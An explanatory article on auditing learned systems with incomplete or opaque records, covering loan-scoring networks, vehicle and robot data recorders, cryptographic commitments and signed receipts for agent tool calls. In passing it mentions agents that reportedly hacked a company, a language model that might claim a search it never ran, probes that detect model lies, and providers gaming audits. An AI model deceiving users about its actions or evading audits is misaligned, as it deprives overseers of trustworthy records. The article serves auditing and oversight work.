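# Auditing learned systems whose internal records are incomplete or opaque

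## What an audit asks, and why the records fall short

An audit is an independent, systematic check of whether a system meets a standard or matches its owner's claims. Auditors have long examined company accounts this way. They now also examine software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as networks that score loan applications, language models that act as agents on a computer, and programs that steer cars using cameras and radar. Here, the provider is the party that runs such a system, and the auditor is the party that checks the provider's claims. A record is any stored trace of what the system received, computed or did.

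Two invented cases show what an auditor has to deal with. In the first, a bank's neural network gives a woman's loan application a score of 0.41 in March. The bank requires at least 0.50, so it refuses her, and she complains in September. In the second, a cyclist crosses the road in front of a self-driving car at night. Its software starts to brake about a second too late, and the car hits him.

About either decision the auditor may ask five questions:

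1. Which system made it? The bank may have replaced its network twice since March, and the car may have received a software update the week before the crash.
2. From what input? The score depends on the income figure that reached the network, which need not be the figure the applicant typed. The braking depends on what the cameras and radar delivered, and when.
3. Did the provider follow the procedure it had declared? The bank may have promised every applicant the same network and the same cut-off. The car's maker may have promised that no other routine could override emergency braking.
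4. Did the result meet the rule? That could be a law against discrimination in lending, or a required stopping distance.
5. Why did the system decide as it did? The applicant wants to know what counted against her, and the crash investigator wants to know why the software took so long to treat a cyclist as an obstacle.

The answer to one of these questions can be good while the answer to another is bad. For example, the bank may have treated every application identically and still have refused one group far more often than the law allows. The order of the questions also matters, because a refusal rate calculated over 10,000 decisions doesn't describe any one network if three different networks made them. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a blog post on automated decisions, makes a similar point about "procedural regularity", which roughly means that the same declared policy governed every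 decision. The post argues that asking whether a system is fair is fruitless without some notion of procedural regularity.

A system is auditable if it lets someone answer such questions. Scientists, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research defined auditability for AI agents as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. They want tamper-evident logs of the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability more broadly, as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. It distinguishes auditability from explainability, so a system nobody can explain may still be auditable. The Singapore definition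 is more about establishing what happened, while the paper's is more about judging whether it was acceptable. Neither requires anyone to be able to explain why the system made its decisions, though reasoning traces may help.

### Five ways a record fails

Some records were never kept. For example, the bank may store the score but discard the 200 input values behind it, because nobody asked for them when engineers designed the system. Verma and colleagues count missing logs and poor documentation among the main organisational obstacles to AI audits. Developers, often busy with several projects, tend to regard documentation as slow and optional.

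Other records were made but later lost. A recorder with limited memory writes new data over old, so data from the seconds before a crash survives only if something stops the recorder in time. A bank that retrains its network every quarter may save the new weights under the old file name, so nobody can run the previous version again.

A provider may also hold a record and keep it back, and an outside auditor can hardly tell a withheld record from one that nobody made. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside research groups would assess its internal models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, allow OpenAI to withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and to choose which employees the assessors may speak to. Auditors can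 also receive incomplete records without such terms, and perhaps without any bad intent. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the company Hugging Face received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

The provider usually writes and stores the log, so it can also alter the log at any point before handing it over. Auditors call a record's freedom from later change its integrity. A record is complete if it includes every event that should have gone into it, and a record can have integrity without being complete. For example, a bank could produce 900 refusals exactly as the system recorded them but leave out the 100 that look worst, which would mislead an auditor even though nothing in the file had been changed.

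Finally, a record may be intact and complete, but nobody can understand it. This is the biggest difference between learned systems and the ledgers auditors are used to.

### Weights without reasons

Suppose the bank had used an old-fashioned scorecard that starts at 300 points, adds 2 for each year in the current job, and subtracts 40 for each missed payment. Anyone could then see the reasons for a refusal, such as the 80 points subtracted for two missed payments.

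A neural network also does arithmetic, but in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $h$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, adds a list of constants $b$, and applies a simple non-linear function $f$ to the result:

$$h_{\text{next}} = f(Wh + b)$$

The output of each layer is the input of the next, and the last layer gives the score. With 200 input values and two hidden layers of 500 numbers each, the bank's network has about 350,000 weights. Training adjusted all of them together to fit past loans. A weight in the second layer multiplies an unnamed mixture of all 200 inputs. An auditor who has the weights and the March input can recompute the score of 0.41 and work out how far it would move if the income were a little higher. But she cannot look up an entry for "short employment history", because the network contains no such entry.

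Testing hypothetical changes to the inputs may not show why a system made a decision. If 3,000 more in income would have changed the decision, income may have been the reason, but a different job or postcode might have changed it too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that many explanations of this type mislead because they fail to identify which inputs caused the output. Asking a language model to explain its answer does not settle the question either, because the justifications it readily produces tend not to match the process that led to the answer.

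Researchers do have tools for reading a network's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers produce for a given input. One is the probe, a small model trained to recognise a property from those numbers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to recognise lies in four open-weight language models, using transcripts in which an instruction had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With full access and the most training data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. On one of the new types, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, probes for two of the models fell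 to about chance. The researchers guess that a probe partly learns traces of the instruction to lie. Better probes may exist, so these figures are a lower bound on what probes can do, but 0.67 is the relevant figure for an auditor investigating an unfamiliar failure.

An auditor may also want to know why the developers built the system as they did. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a trained model gives no insight into its developers' reasoning, although much of US law considers intent. Their example is Facebook's News Feed, where around 2017 one of the training objectives gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor with access to the training procedure would have found this weighting.

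### How much the auditor may see

Casper and colleagues sort access to a system as follows:

- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. At the bank, she submits made-up applications and reads the scores.
- Grey-box access adds some inner values, such as certain activations or the probabilities behind an output.
- White-box access opens the whole network: the weights, the activations, the gradients (how the output shifts when an input or weight shifts a little) and the freedom to fine-tune, that is, to train the network further.
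- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the network: source code, documentation, training data, details of deployment, the findings of the provider's own tests.

A log of past decisions would belong with the outside-the-box material, and it matters a good deal for the two cases. For example, auditors cannot recover the radar signal from that night by querying the car's software today.

Outside evaluators still usually get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Casper and colleagues think this is not enough, mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A finite set of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule failures out without further assumptions, and tests tend to miss failures that only rare inputs trigger. Queries also run the parts of a system together, so the auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A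 developer who knows the test can also adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

White-box access offers another type of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could determine from the model's internal representations whether a user had identified as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. The bank's auditor could try the same test with ethnicity, but she would learn only that the classifiers she tried had failed, not that every classifier would. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and regard deeper access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

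Cen and Alur argue that an auditor needs, at minimum, black-box access to the trained model. The same training data or architecture can yield many models that behave differently, so evidence from those sources is only suggestive, whereas outputs come from the particular system under audit. Queries also require few resources, and the same test can be used on many systems, including the next version of this one. But stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the product, a risk lawmakers have taken seriously. California's consumer privacy law, for instance, requires risk assessments but doesn't require businesses to divulge trade secrets in them.

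The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur agree that queries alone are sometimes not enough. But they overstate the case for queries when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the provider lets the auditor query the same model it serves to everyone else.

The security worries have some basis. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even output probabilities can let an evaluator work out a model's size and architecture, and that someone who knows a provider's safety filters well could leak ways around them. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear evaluators inside their offices could carry proprietary knowledge to rivals. One person with knowledge of past dealings told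 Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property. This overlap seems to be the real difficulty, because a confidentiality agreement doesn't remove it from the published report.

To guard against leaks, Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, secure rooms at the provider's site, and legal duties like those that bind financial auditors. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They add that a provider's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire, may be a greater risk than auditors.

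Charnock and colleagues propose describing evaluators' access on a three-level scale, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. In practice, evaluators get something in between. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model and read its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. Charnock and colleagues rightly treat time as a separate aspect of access, since two evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

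How much deeper levels of access help depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, measured this in an experiment where a probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers. For the larger probes, increasing the number of queries from a few to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

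In another experiment, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), however many queries she made. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. These figures are averaged over all the query budgets in the experiment, including the smallest. Access to internals let the auditor do better than chance but still left plenty of doubt, even though the simulated cheat passed on genuine activations from the wrong input and did not try to forge any.

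So an auditor with enough queries can learn a lot about whether the bank's refusals meet the rule on average. She will find it much harder to establish from outside whether a given answer came from the input she sent.

### Fixing a record in time

Even white-box access shows an auditor the provider's files only as they are on the day of her visit. To check whether the files were the same at an earlier date, she needs cryptographic methods.

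A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, changing one digit gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. If the bank published the hash of its weight file in March, the auditor can hash the file it gives her in September and compare the two hashes.

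A digital signature ties data to a signer. Producing a valid signature requires a private key that the signer keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A bank that has signed the score of 0.41 cannot easily disown it later, but the score may still be wrong.

A commitment fixes data in advance while keeping them hidden. The bank can hash the record $R$ together with a long random number $s$ and publish $H(s, R)$. Without $s$, if the record has only a few possible values, such as "granted" and "refused", anyone could hash each one and see which matches. To open the commitment, the bank reveals $s$ and $R$.

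A Merkle tree does this for many records at once. Say the bank decides four applications on one day in March, and the refusal is $R_3$. It commits to each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

$$L_i = H(s_i, R_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

$$A = H(L_1, L_2), \qquad B = H(L_3, L_4), \qquad T = H(A, B)$$

That evening the bank signs the top value $T$ and sends it to the regulator. In September the auditor asks for $R_3$, and the bank gives her $R_3$, $s_3$, $L_4$ and $A$. She computes $L_3$ from the record and its random number, $B$ from $L_3$ and $L_4$, and the top value from $A$ and $B$. If it equals the $T$ that the regulator received, the record is the one from March. If the bank had changed even one digit of the applicant's income over the summer, $L_3$ would differ, and so would $B$ and the top value. The auditor sees only hashes derived from the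 other three applicants' records. Each doubling of the records adds one level to the tree, so checking one record among a million takes about 20 hashes from the bank.

The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes how to combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The public could use the resulting audit log to check that every decision came from the same policy.

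The tree lets the auditor detect lost and withheld records as well as altered ones. If a bank has committed to four records and can open only three, it has to explain the fourth, whether it lost the record or is hiding it. But the auditor can't use the tree to detect an application the bank never recorded. If five people applied that day and the bank entered four, every check she runs will succeed.

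## Recorders in vehicles and robots

In the crash with the cyclist, most of the evidence the auditor wants stayed in memory for only a few seconds before newer readings replaced it. Whether any of it survives depends on the car's recorder, which engineers designed mostly for collisions between cars.

### From sensor to storage

A car cannot sensibly keep everything its sensors produce. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020) described the sensors on their test cars in *nuScenes*, a public dataset for research on self-driving. Each car had six cameras, which took 12 pictures a second at 1,600 by 900 pixels. At one byte per pixel before compression, the cameras alone produce

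$$6 \times 12 \times 1600 \times 900 \approx 104 \text{ million bytes per second,}$$

or about 373 gigabytes in an hour of driving. A thousand such cars on the road for ten hours a day would produce 3.7 million gigabytes daily, and that leaves out the laser scanner, which adds up to 1.4 million measured points per second. Compression shrinks these figures a lot. But nearly all of the footage shows uneventful driving, and much of it shows passers-by who never agreed to appear in it, so manufacturers have good reasons to discard most of it.

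Most recorders therefore keep a short window around an event. The best-known type is the event data recorder, which usually sits in the unit that controls the airbags. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets out how it must work in cars and light vans:

1. The recorder continuously writes the latest readings into a temporary memory, over the oldest ones. This memory loses its contents if the power fails.
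2. A trigger marks an event. The car's speed must change by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, either lengthwise or sideways, or a restraint such as an airbag must fire. In cars that have a system outside the cabin to protect pedestrians, such as a bonnet that pops up, its activation is also a trigger.
3. The recorder copies the window around the event into permanent memory, which has room for at least three events.
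4. Once that memory is full, new events replace old ones, normally the oldest first. The recorder locks an event against overwriting if an airbag fired or the pedestrian protection activated. It also locks severe frontal impacts in cars without frontal airbags or similar restraints.
5. An investigator downloads the data.

If an event crosses the speed threshold but no airbag fires, the recorder usually leaves the record unlocked, so later events can overwrite it. In a car with room for three events, three later events of the same type would be enough to erase it.

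The copying can also fail halfway, so each file has a yes-or-no field that shows whether the recorder finished. It must be impossible to switch the recorder off, and the permanent memory must survive a standard crash test. The regulation leaves the rules on download tools to national law. In the United States, an analyst must be able to read the data with commercially available equipment and without the manufacturer's help (Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues, 2020, *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles*).

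### What three recorders keep

Engineers designed the event data recorder to study crash forces and airbags. Two newer designs are for cars that drive themselves. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a "data storage system for automated driving" in cars with automated lane keeping, which steers, accelerates and brakes on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (J3197, 2021), a voluntary standard from an engineers' association, covers cars that perform the whole driving task while the system is on, including those that may hand control back to a person.

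| | Event data recorder | Storage under Regulation 157 | J3197 logger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Reconstruct the car's motion and the restraints' response | Establish whether the person or the system was driving | Show what led up to a crash when no human was driving |
| What starts a recording | A sudden change of speed, or a safety device firing | A change of control, an emergency manoeuvre, a failure, a detected collision | An event that crosses a set threshold |
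| Period covered | 5 seconds before; mostly up to 250 milliseconds after | Separate entries over a long period | 5 seconds before; up to 250 milliseconds after for impact and rollover sensors |
| Evidence of perception | Status of functions such as emergency braking | None beyond the type of event | Data from sensors such as cameras and laser scanners |

The event data recorder stores speed, accelerator, brake and steering data twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. It also stores whether automatic emergency braking was off, faulty, inactive, warning or engaged. If a car hits a cyclist, the cyclist's family might learn from this data that the car braked by itself. They could not learn whether the software had mistaken the cyclist for a shadow or a parked van, because the required data include no images or list of detected objects.

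The family might not even learn whether the car braked late, because the regulation allows some error in the timing of these samples. A reading labelled "one second before" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, so the error can be as large as the one-second delay the family wants to prove.

The required data also omit the date, time, location and vehicle identification number. They do include how many times the car had been started by the time of the crash, and the download adds the count when the data are downloaded. An investigator can compare the two counts to see how many times someone started the car in between. Otherwise she depends on her own notes to show which car and crash the file belongs to.

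The storage system under Regulation 157 fills some of these gaps. Every entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where relevant, a reason, such as "override by braking" for the end of automated driving. The software version present at the time must also be identifiable, so the auditor can answer her first question, which system made the decision, at least to the level of the version number. According to a footnote, 2,500 entries correspond to about six months of use. After that, the system deletes the oldest entries first.

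But an entry for the start of an emergency manoeuvre records only that it started and when. It doesn't show which object the car reacted to or how long the sensors had been detecting it. The system would probably not have been on in our crash anyway, since the regulation covers roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation also requires only "adequate protection" against manipulation such as erasure, and does not specify signatures or any other method that would let an outsider check for tampering.

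SAE International's J3197 comes closest to what the auditor needs. SAE notes that only the driving system might have observed a collision, and it expects investigators to combine the logger's sensor data with the event data recorder's file. It recommends recording five seconds of data before the event because, it says, there are "no facts to support" the idea that more data would change any analysis.

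Five seconds of data before a crash may be too little to explain it, because a planning error can begin well before then. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. A five-second recording would have missed the first detection but kept most of the misclassifications, so the NTSB might still have reached the same conclusion.

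All three designs are weakest at recording planning. To explain why a car braked late for a cyclist, an investigator would want the paths the software predicted for the cyclist, the manoeuvres it considered and the scores it gave them. The two UN regulations require none of this, and J3197's published scope mentions sensor data but not the planner's options. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025) similarly concludes that recorder standards in general lack the detailed design requirements that automated driving needs.

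### Crashes too gentle to trigger storage

Even an event data recorder that can store the right data is of no use if a crash doesn't trigger it. Böhm and colleagues warn that many crashes with pedestrians and cyclists don't trigger the recorder, because they hardly slow the car.

Say a car of 1,800 kg is travelling at 50 km/h when it hits a cyclist crossing its path, who weighs 90 kg with his bicycle. If the car carries him along, conservation of momentum gives its loss of speed as

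$$\Delta v = \frac{90}{1800 + 90} \times 50 \approx 2.4 \text{ km/h.}$$

The recorder triggers when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The collision with the cyclist slows the car by 2.4 km/h, and braking about as hard as tyres normally allow takes off another 5.3 km/h in the same period. The total of 7.7 km/h doesn't trigger the recorder, though it would if the car were travelling slightly faster. A glancing collision slows the car less because the cyclist takes away less of its momentum.

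The trigger for pedestrian protection systems was meant for such crashes, but Regulation 160 doesn't require cars to have these systems. So whether the cyclist's injury is recorded may depend on whether the car has a pop-up bonnet.

Driver-assistance systems may save data about a crash even when the airbag unit does not. Böhm and colleagues imagine a cyclist who swerves in front of a modern car and dies. The airbag unit stores nothing, but the driver-assistance systems register the collision and save video and a record of the objects the car had detected, in a memory that only the manufacturer can read. Someone moves the vehicles before the police arrive, so the physical traces leave wide margins of error. If the stored data show that the crash was unavoidable, the manufacturer will probably give them to the court. If they show a malfunction, Böhm and colleagues doubt that the court would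 receive the complete set, since no standard specifies what the car should have saved and the manufacturer can say that certain data were never stored.

They also describe a real crash between a car and a motorcycle in a 30 km/h zone. Investigators could tell from how far the rider was thrown that he had been speeding, but such calculations can be off by 10 km/h either way. Neither vehicle had a recorder that an outsider could read. The car had sent its camera footage to the manufacturer, and investigators obtained it with a prosecutor's order. The footage confirmed the speeding and showed that a third vehicle had blocked the car driver's view, which nobody could have worked out from the damage.

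### When the manufacturer holds the data

The best-documented dispute over such data is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran past a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly hurt.

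Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in the federal court in Miami and asked for the data the car had collected just before the crash, which Tesla said it did not have. According to The Washington Post's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash. Then a hacker found it* (2025), the plaintiffs turned to a hacker who specialises in Tesla's computers, and he recovered the data from the car's Autopilot unit. Deleting a file often removes only the entry that points to it, and the contents remain until other data overwrite them.

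The recovered material showed that the car had sent a crash file to Tesla within minutes of the collision. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Its lawyers admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

The two sides relied on different parts of the evidence. Tesla blamed McGee, who overrode the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. An event data recorder captures that kind of driver input well. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected obstacles ahead but did not brake or warn him in time. To show this, they needed the perception data in the crash file. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn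 the verdict or order a new trial.

We can't tell from the verdict how much weight the jurors gave to any one file, and they also heard a good deal about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. But the case shows that a manufacturer's statement that data are unavailable needs checking. The plaintiffs could check Tesla's only because they had the physical computer and could pay someone to examine it.

Vehicle data can also count against the driver. After a crash in Texas in 2026, the NTSB found from the vehicle's data that the driver had overridden the system. Such data is valuable because a driver may misremember what he did or have a reason to misreport it. The finding establishes who was in control at that moment, but not whether the system should have warned the driver earlier or been easier to understand. In the Benavides case, the jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had been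 pressing the accelerator.

Access to records matters for crash statistics as well as for single crashes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and publishes the reports. Each report has coded fields, such as the date and the severity of any injury, and a narrative of what happened. Tesla had the narratives for its robotaxis redacted as confidential business information, while its competitor Waymo let the public read its own. Readers could count Tesla's crashes from the coded fields but often could not tell whether the robotaxi had hit something or another driver had hit it while it was stopped. The narratives became public in May 2026, but they were Tesla's own summaries, and readers could not check them against the sensor data.

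### The new UN rules

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the rules as two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The second is for countries such as the United States and China, which do not take part in the UN's system of mutual vehicle approvals and have to write the rules into national law.

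News reports give different start dates for the rules. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date about a month after its publication, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

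WAM reports that vehicles under the new rules must have a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes them available for oversight. The drafters went further than Regulation 157 on perception by making images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it, in a correction from April 2026 listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). At the data rate of the nuScenes cameras, those 14 seconds would fill about 1.5 gigabytes before compression, which is easy to store. The drafters changed the data recording specifications again before adoption, so the final window may differ. With images, an investigator could at least see whether and when the cyclist was visible. But a car that saves images only around a triggering event will save none if the collision is too gentle to count as one.

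Access to the data is also still unsettled. At a meeting in May 2026, the UN working group on recorders planned guidance on what "readily accessible" data means, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That definition could matter as much as the list of data, because in the Benavides case the file existed and the dispute was over obtaining it.

The new storage rules would not have covered McGee's car, because Autopilot assists a driver who remains responsible. The relevant work for such cars is the next revision of the event data recorder. The group has discussed adding data from driver-assistance systems and systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* schedules this step for March 2027 and another for November 2028.

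### An ethical black box for robots

Robots in homes, shops and hospitals have no comparable recorder rules. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and relevant data about the robot's internal state. They and two colleagues published a draft standard in 2022 that covers sensor data, motor commands and the robot's control decisions. The car recorders don't store control decisions. With a record of them, an investigator could distinguish a robot that failed to detect a person from one that detected her and chose the wrong action.

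Continuous recording suits robots better than recording triggered by a sudden change of speed, because many robot accidents involve no impact. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues imagine an elderly woman who lives with a care robot. A neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders about, although it should have called for help. The robot's failure to call would not trigger a recording, because it involves no sudden change of speed. To practise investigating such cases, they designed mock accidents in which volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators, who use both interviews and the robot's log.

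The neighbour can describe where the woman lay and how the robot was moving, but she arrived after the fall. The log can show when the robot last detected the woman and whether it tried to call anyone. If its sensors missed the fall, though, the log will record nothing unusual, and the investigators will need the neighbour's account to know that the log is incomplete.

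## Signed receipts for decisions and actions

The investigators of the care-robot accident depended on a neighbour who happened to look in. A bank, or a company that runs a software agent, can arrange for outside evidence in advance by issuing receipts, which are signed statements that a particular decision or action took place. Someone can keep a receipt and present it later, so an applicant who still has one from March doesn't have to rely on the bank's files in September.

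### One refusal, field by field

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant on 14 March, in its 51,807th decision of the year. The receipt might have these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number, $n$ | 51,807 |
| Input hash, $I_n$ | Hash of the 200 input values and a random number |
| Output hash, $O_n$ | Hash of "0.41, refused" and another random number |
| Version, $V_n$ | Hash of the weight file and of the rule that sets the cut-off at 0.50 |
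| Time, $t_n$ | 14 March, 10:02:11 |
| Link, $h_{n-1}$ | Hash of receipt 51,806 |
| Signature, $\sigma_n$ | The bank's signature on the hash of all the fields above |

With $H$ for the hash function, the last two steps are

$$h_n = H(n, I_n, O_n, V_n, t_n, h_{n-1}), \qquad \sigma_n = \text{Sign}(h_n)$$

The receipts form a hash chain because each one contains the hash of the one before it. The bank gives the applicant the receipt, her score and the random numbers, so she can recompute the hashes of her own data.

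The same fields work for an agent's tool call, a request to another program, such as one to send an email. The input is the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment, and the output is the program's reply. The arguments are easy to forget. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the seven minimum fields for an audit record in a draft internet standard for agents include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. An agent could meet that minimum with a log that shows it sent an email but not to whom.

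Now suppose that someone without the bank's signing key tampers with its files over the summer. The auditor can detect each of these changes:

| Change | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A higher income in the stored application | The stored input no longer matches $I_n$ |
| A score of 0.47 instead of 0.41 in the decision file | The stored output no longer matches $O_n$ |
| New weights under the old file name | The weight file no longer matches $V_n$ |
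| A date of 12 March on the receipt | The signature is invalid, and the link in receipt 51,808 no longer matches |
| Receipt 51,807 missing | A number is missing, and the link in receipt 51,808 matches no receipt |

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a similar chain that used an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key, in place of a signature. The researchers tried five attacks 100 times each on logs of ten entries: changing a field, deleting an entry from the middle, swapping two entries, replacing an HMAC with random characters, and forging the first entry while adjusting the link in the next. The check caught all 500 attempts. The mathematics implies this result when the attacker lacks the key, so the trials mainly tested the code. None of the attacks removed the newest entries. Removing them leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so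 even an attacker without the key could do it unnoticed, unless somebody else knows how long the chain was.

A signature also protects only the fields that go into it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes receipts for tool calls that include the number of results a search returned. According to the text, changing this number invalidates the signature, but the printed formula leaves the number out. If the software follows the formula, someone could change the number from three to five and the signature would still be valid.

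A receipt also cannot replace the record behind it. If the bank loses the 200 input values, nobody can recover them from the hash. The auditor can use the hash only to check a copy, if one turns up.

### Who signs

So far the bank has signed its own receipts, so it could have put false information in them from the start, including a false time.

With agents, the software around the model can sign instead. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the language model can only request a tool call. The runtime, the program that carries out these requests, makes the call and signs a receipt with a key the model never sees. If the model then tells its user that it searched her inbox and found three emails, the runtime can look for a matching receipt, which won't exist if the model invented the search. But the company that operates the agent usually controls the runtime too, so it could forge receipts. NabaOS also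 uses an HMAC, where the same key makes and checks receipts. An outside auditor would need that key to check receipts and could also use it to forge them, so they would be poor evidence in a dispute.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the party on the receiving end should sign. His protocol, Sello, works like this:

1. An agent calls a service, say a payment company, and presents an access token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. The issuer of the token has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
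2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with the service's own key.
5. It submits the receipt to a public log, which returns proof that the receipt is included.

The owner later searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key. Each receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and an owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check it. Figuera used a simulated log, so these times don't include network delays.

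The burden is small, but the payment company has little reason to take it on. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero. He also compares it with seven other receipt systems and says that the receiving service doesn't sign in any of them. But by his own description of one of them, Signet, the server that an agent calls has signed its responses with its own key since version 0.4. The idea may be a little less rare than he suggests.

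| Who signs | What a valid receipt proves | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider asserted that it made this decision | The provider, for the content of every field |
| The runtime | The runtime recorded this tool call, so the model did not invent it | Whoever operates the runtime and holds its key |
| The receiving party | That party asserted that it got this request and gave this answer | The receiving party, including that it isn't colluding with the provider |

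An auditor can establish more by combining records from several sources. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. Zhao first narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, and to a policy under which a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. The relevant logs are the agent's own, an authorisation server's log of approvals, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries.

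For one email, all three logs agree. For another, sent to a press address on 6 March, the agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the authorisation server's log contains no approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, this one email refutes the claim for the whole month. For a third email, the server's log for the relevant hour has been lost. Zhao calls this case undecidable and warns against reporting a violation, because the approval may have existed. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to an approval.

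### Why a chain cannot show omission

Suppose now that the bank itself wants refusal 51,807 to disappear. It has the signing key, so it deletes the receipt, gives its number to the next decision and computes a new hash:

$$h'_{51807} = H(51807, I_{51808}, O_{51808}, V_{51808}, t_{51808}, h_{51806})$$

The bank signs this hash, uses it as the link in the next receipt, and continues to the end of the chain. Every signature is then valid, every link matches and no number is missing. At the speed Figuera measured, a laptop could issue a million new receipts in under ten minutes. The bank would not need to reissue any receipts if it never recorded the refusal.

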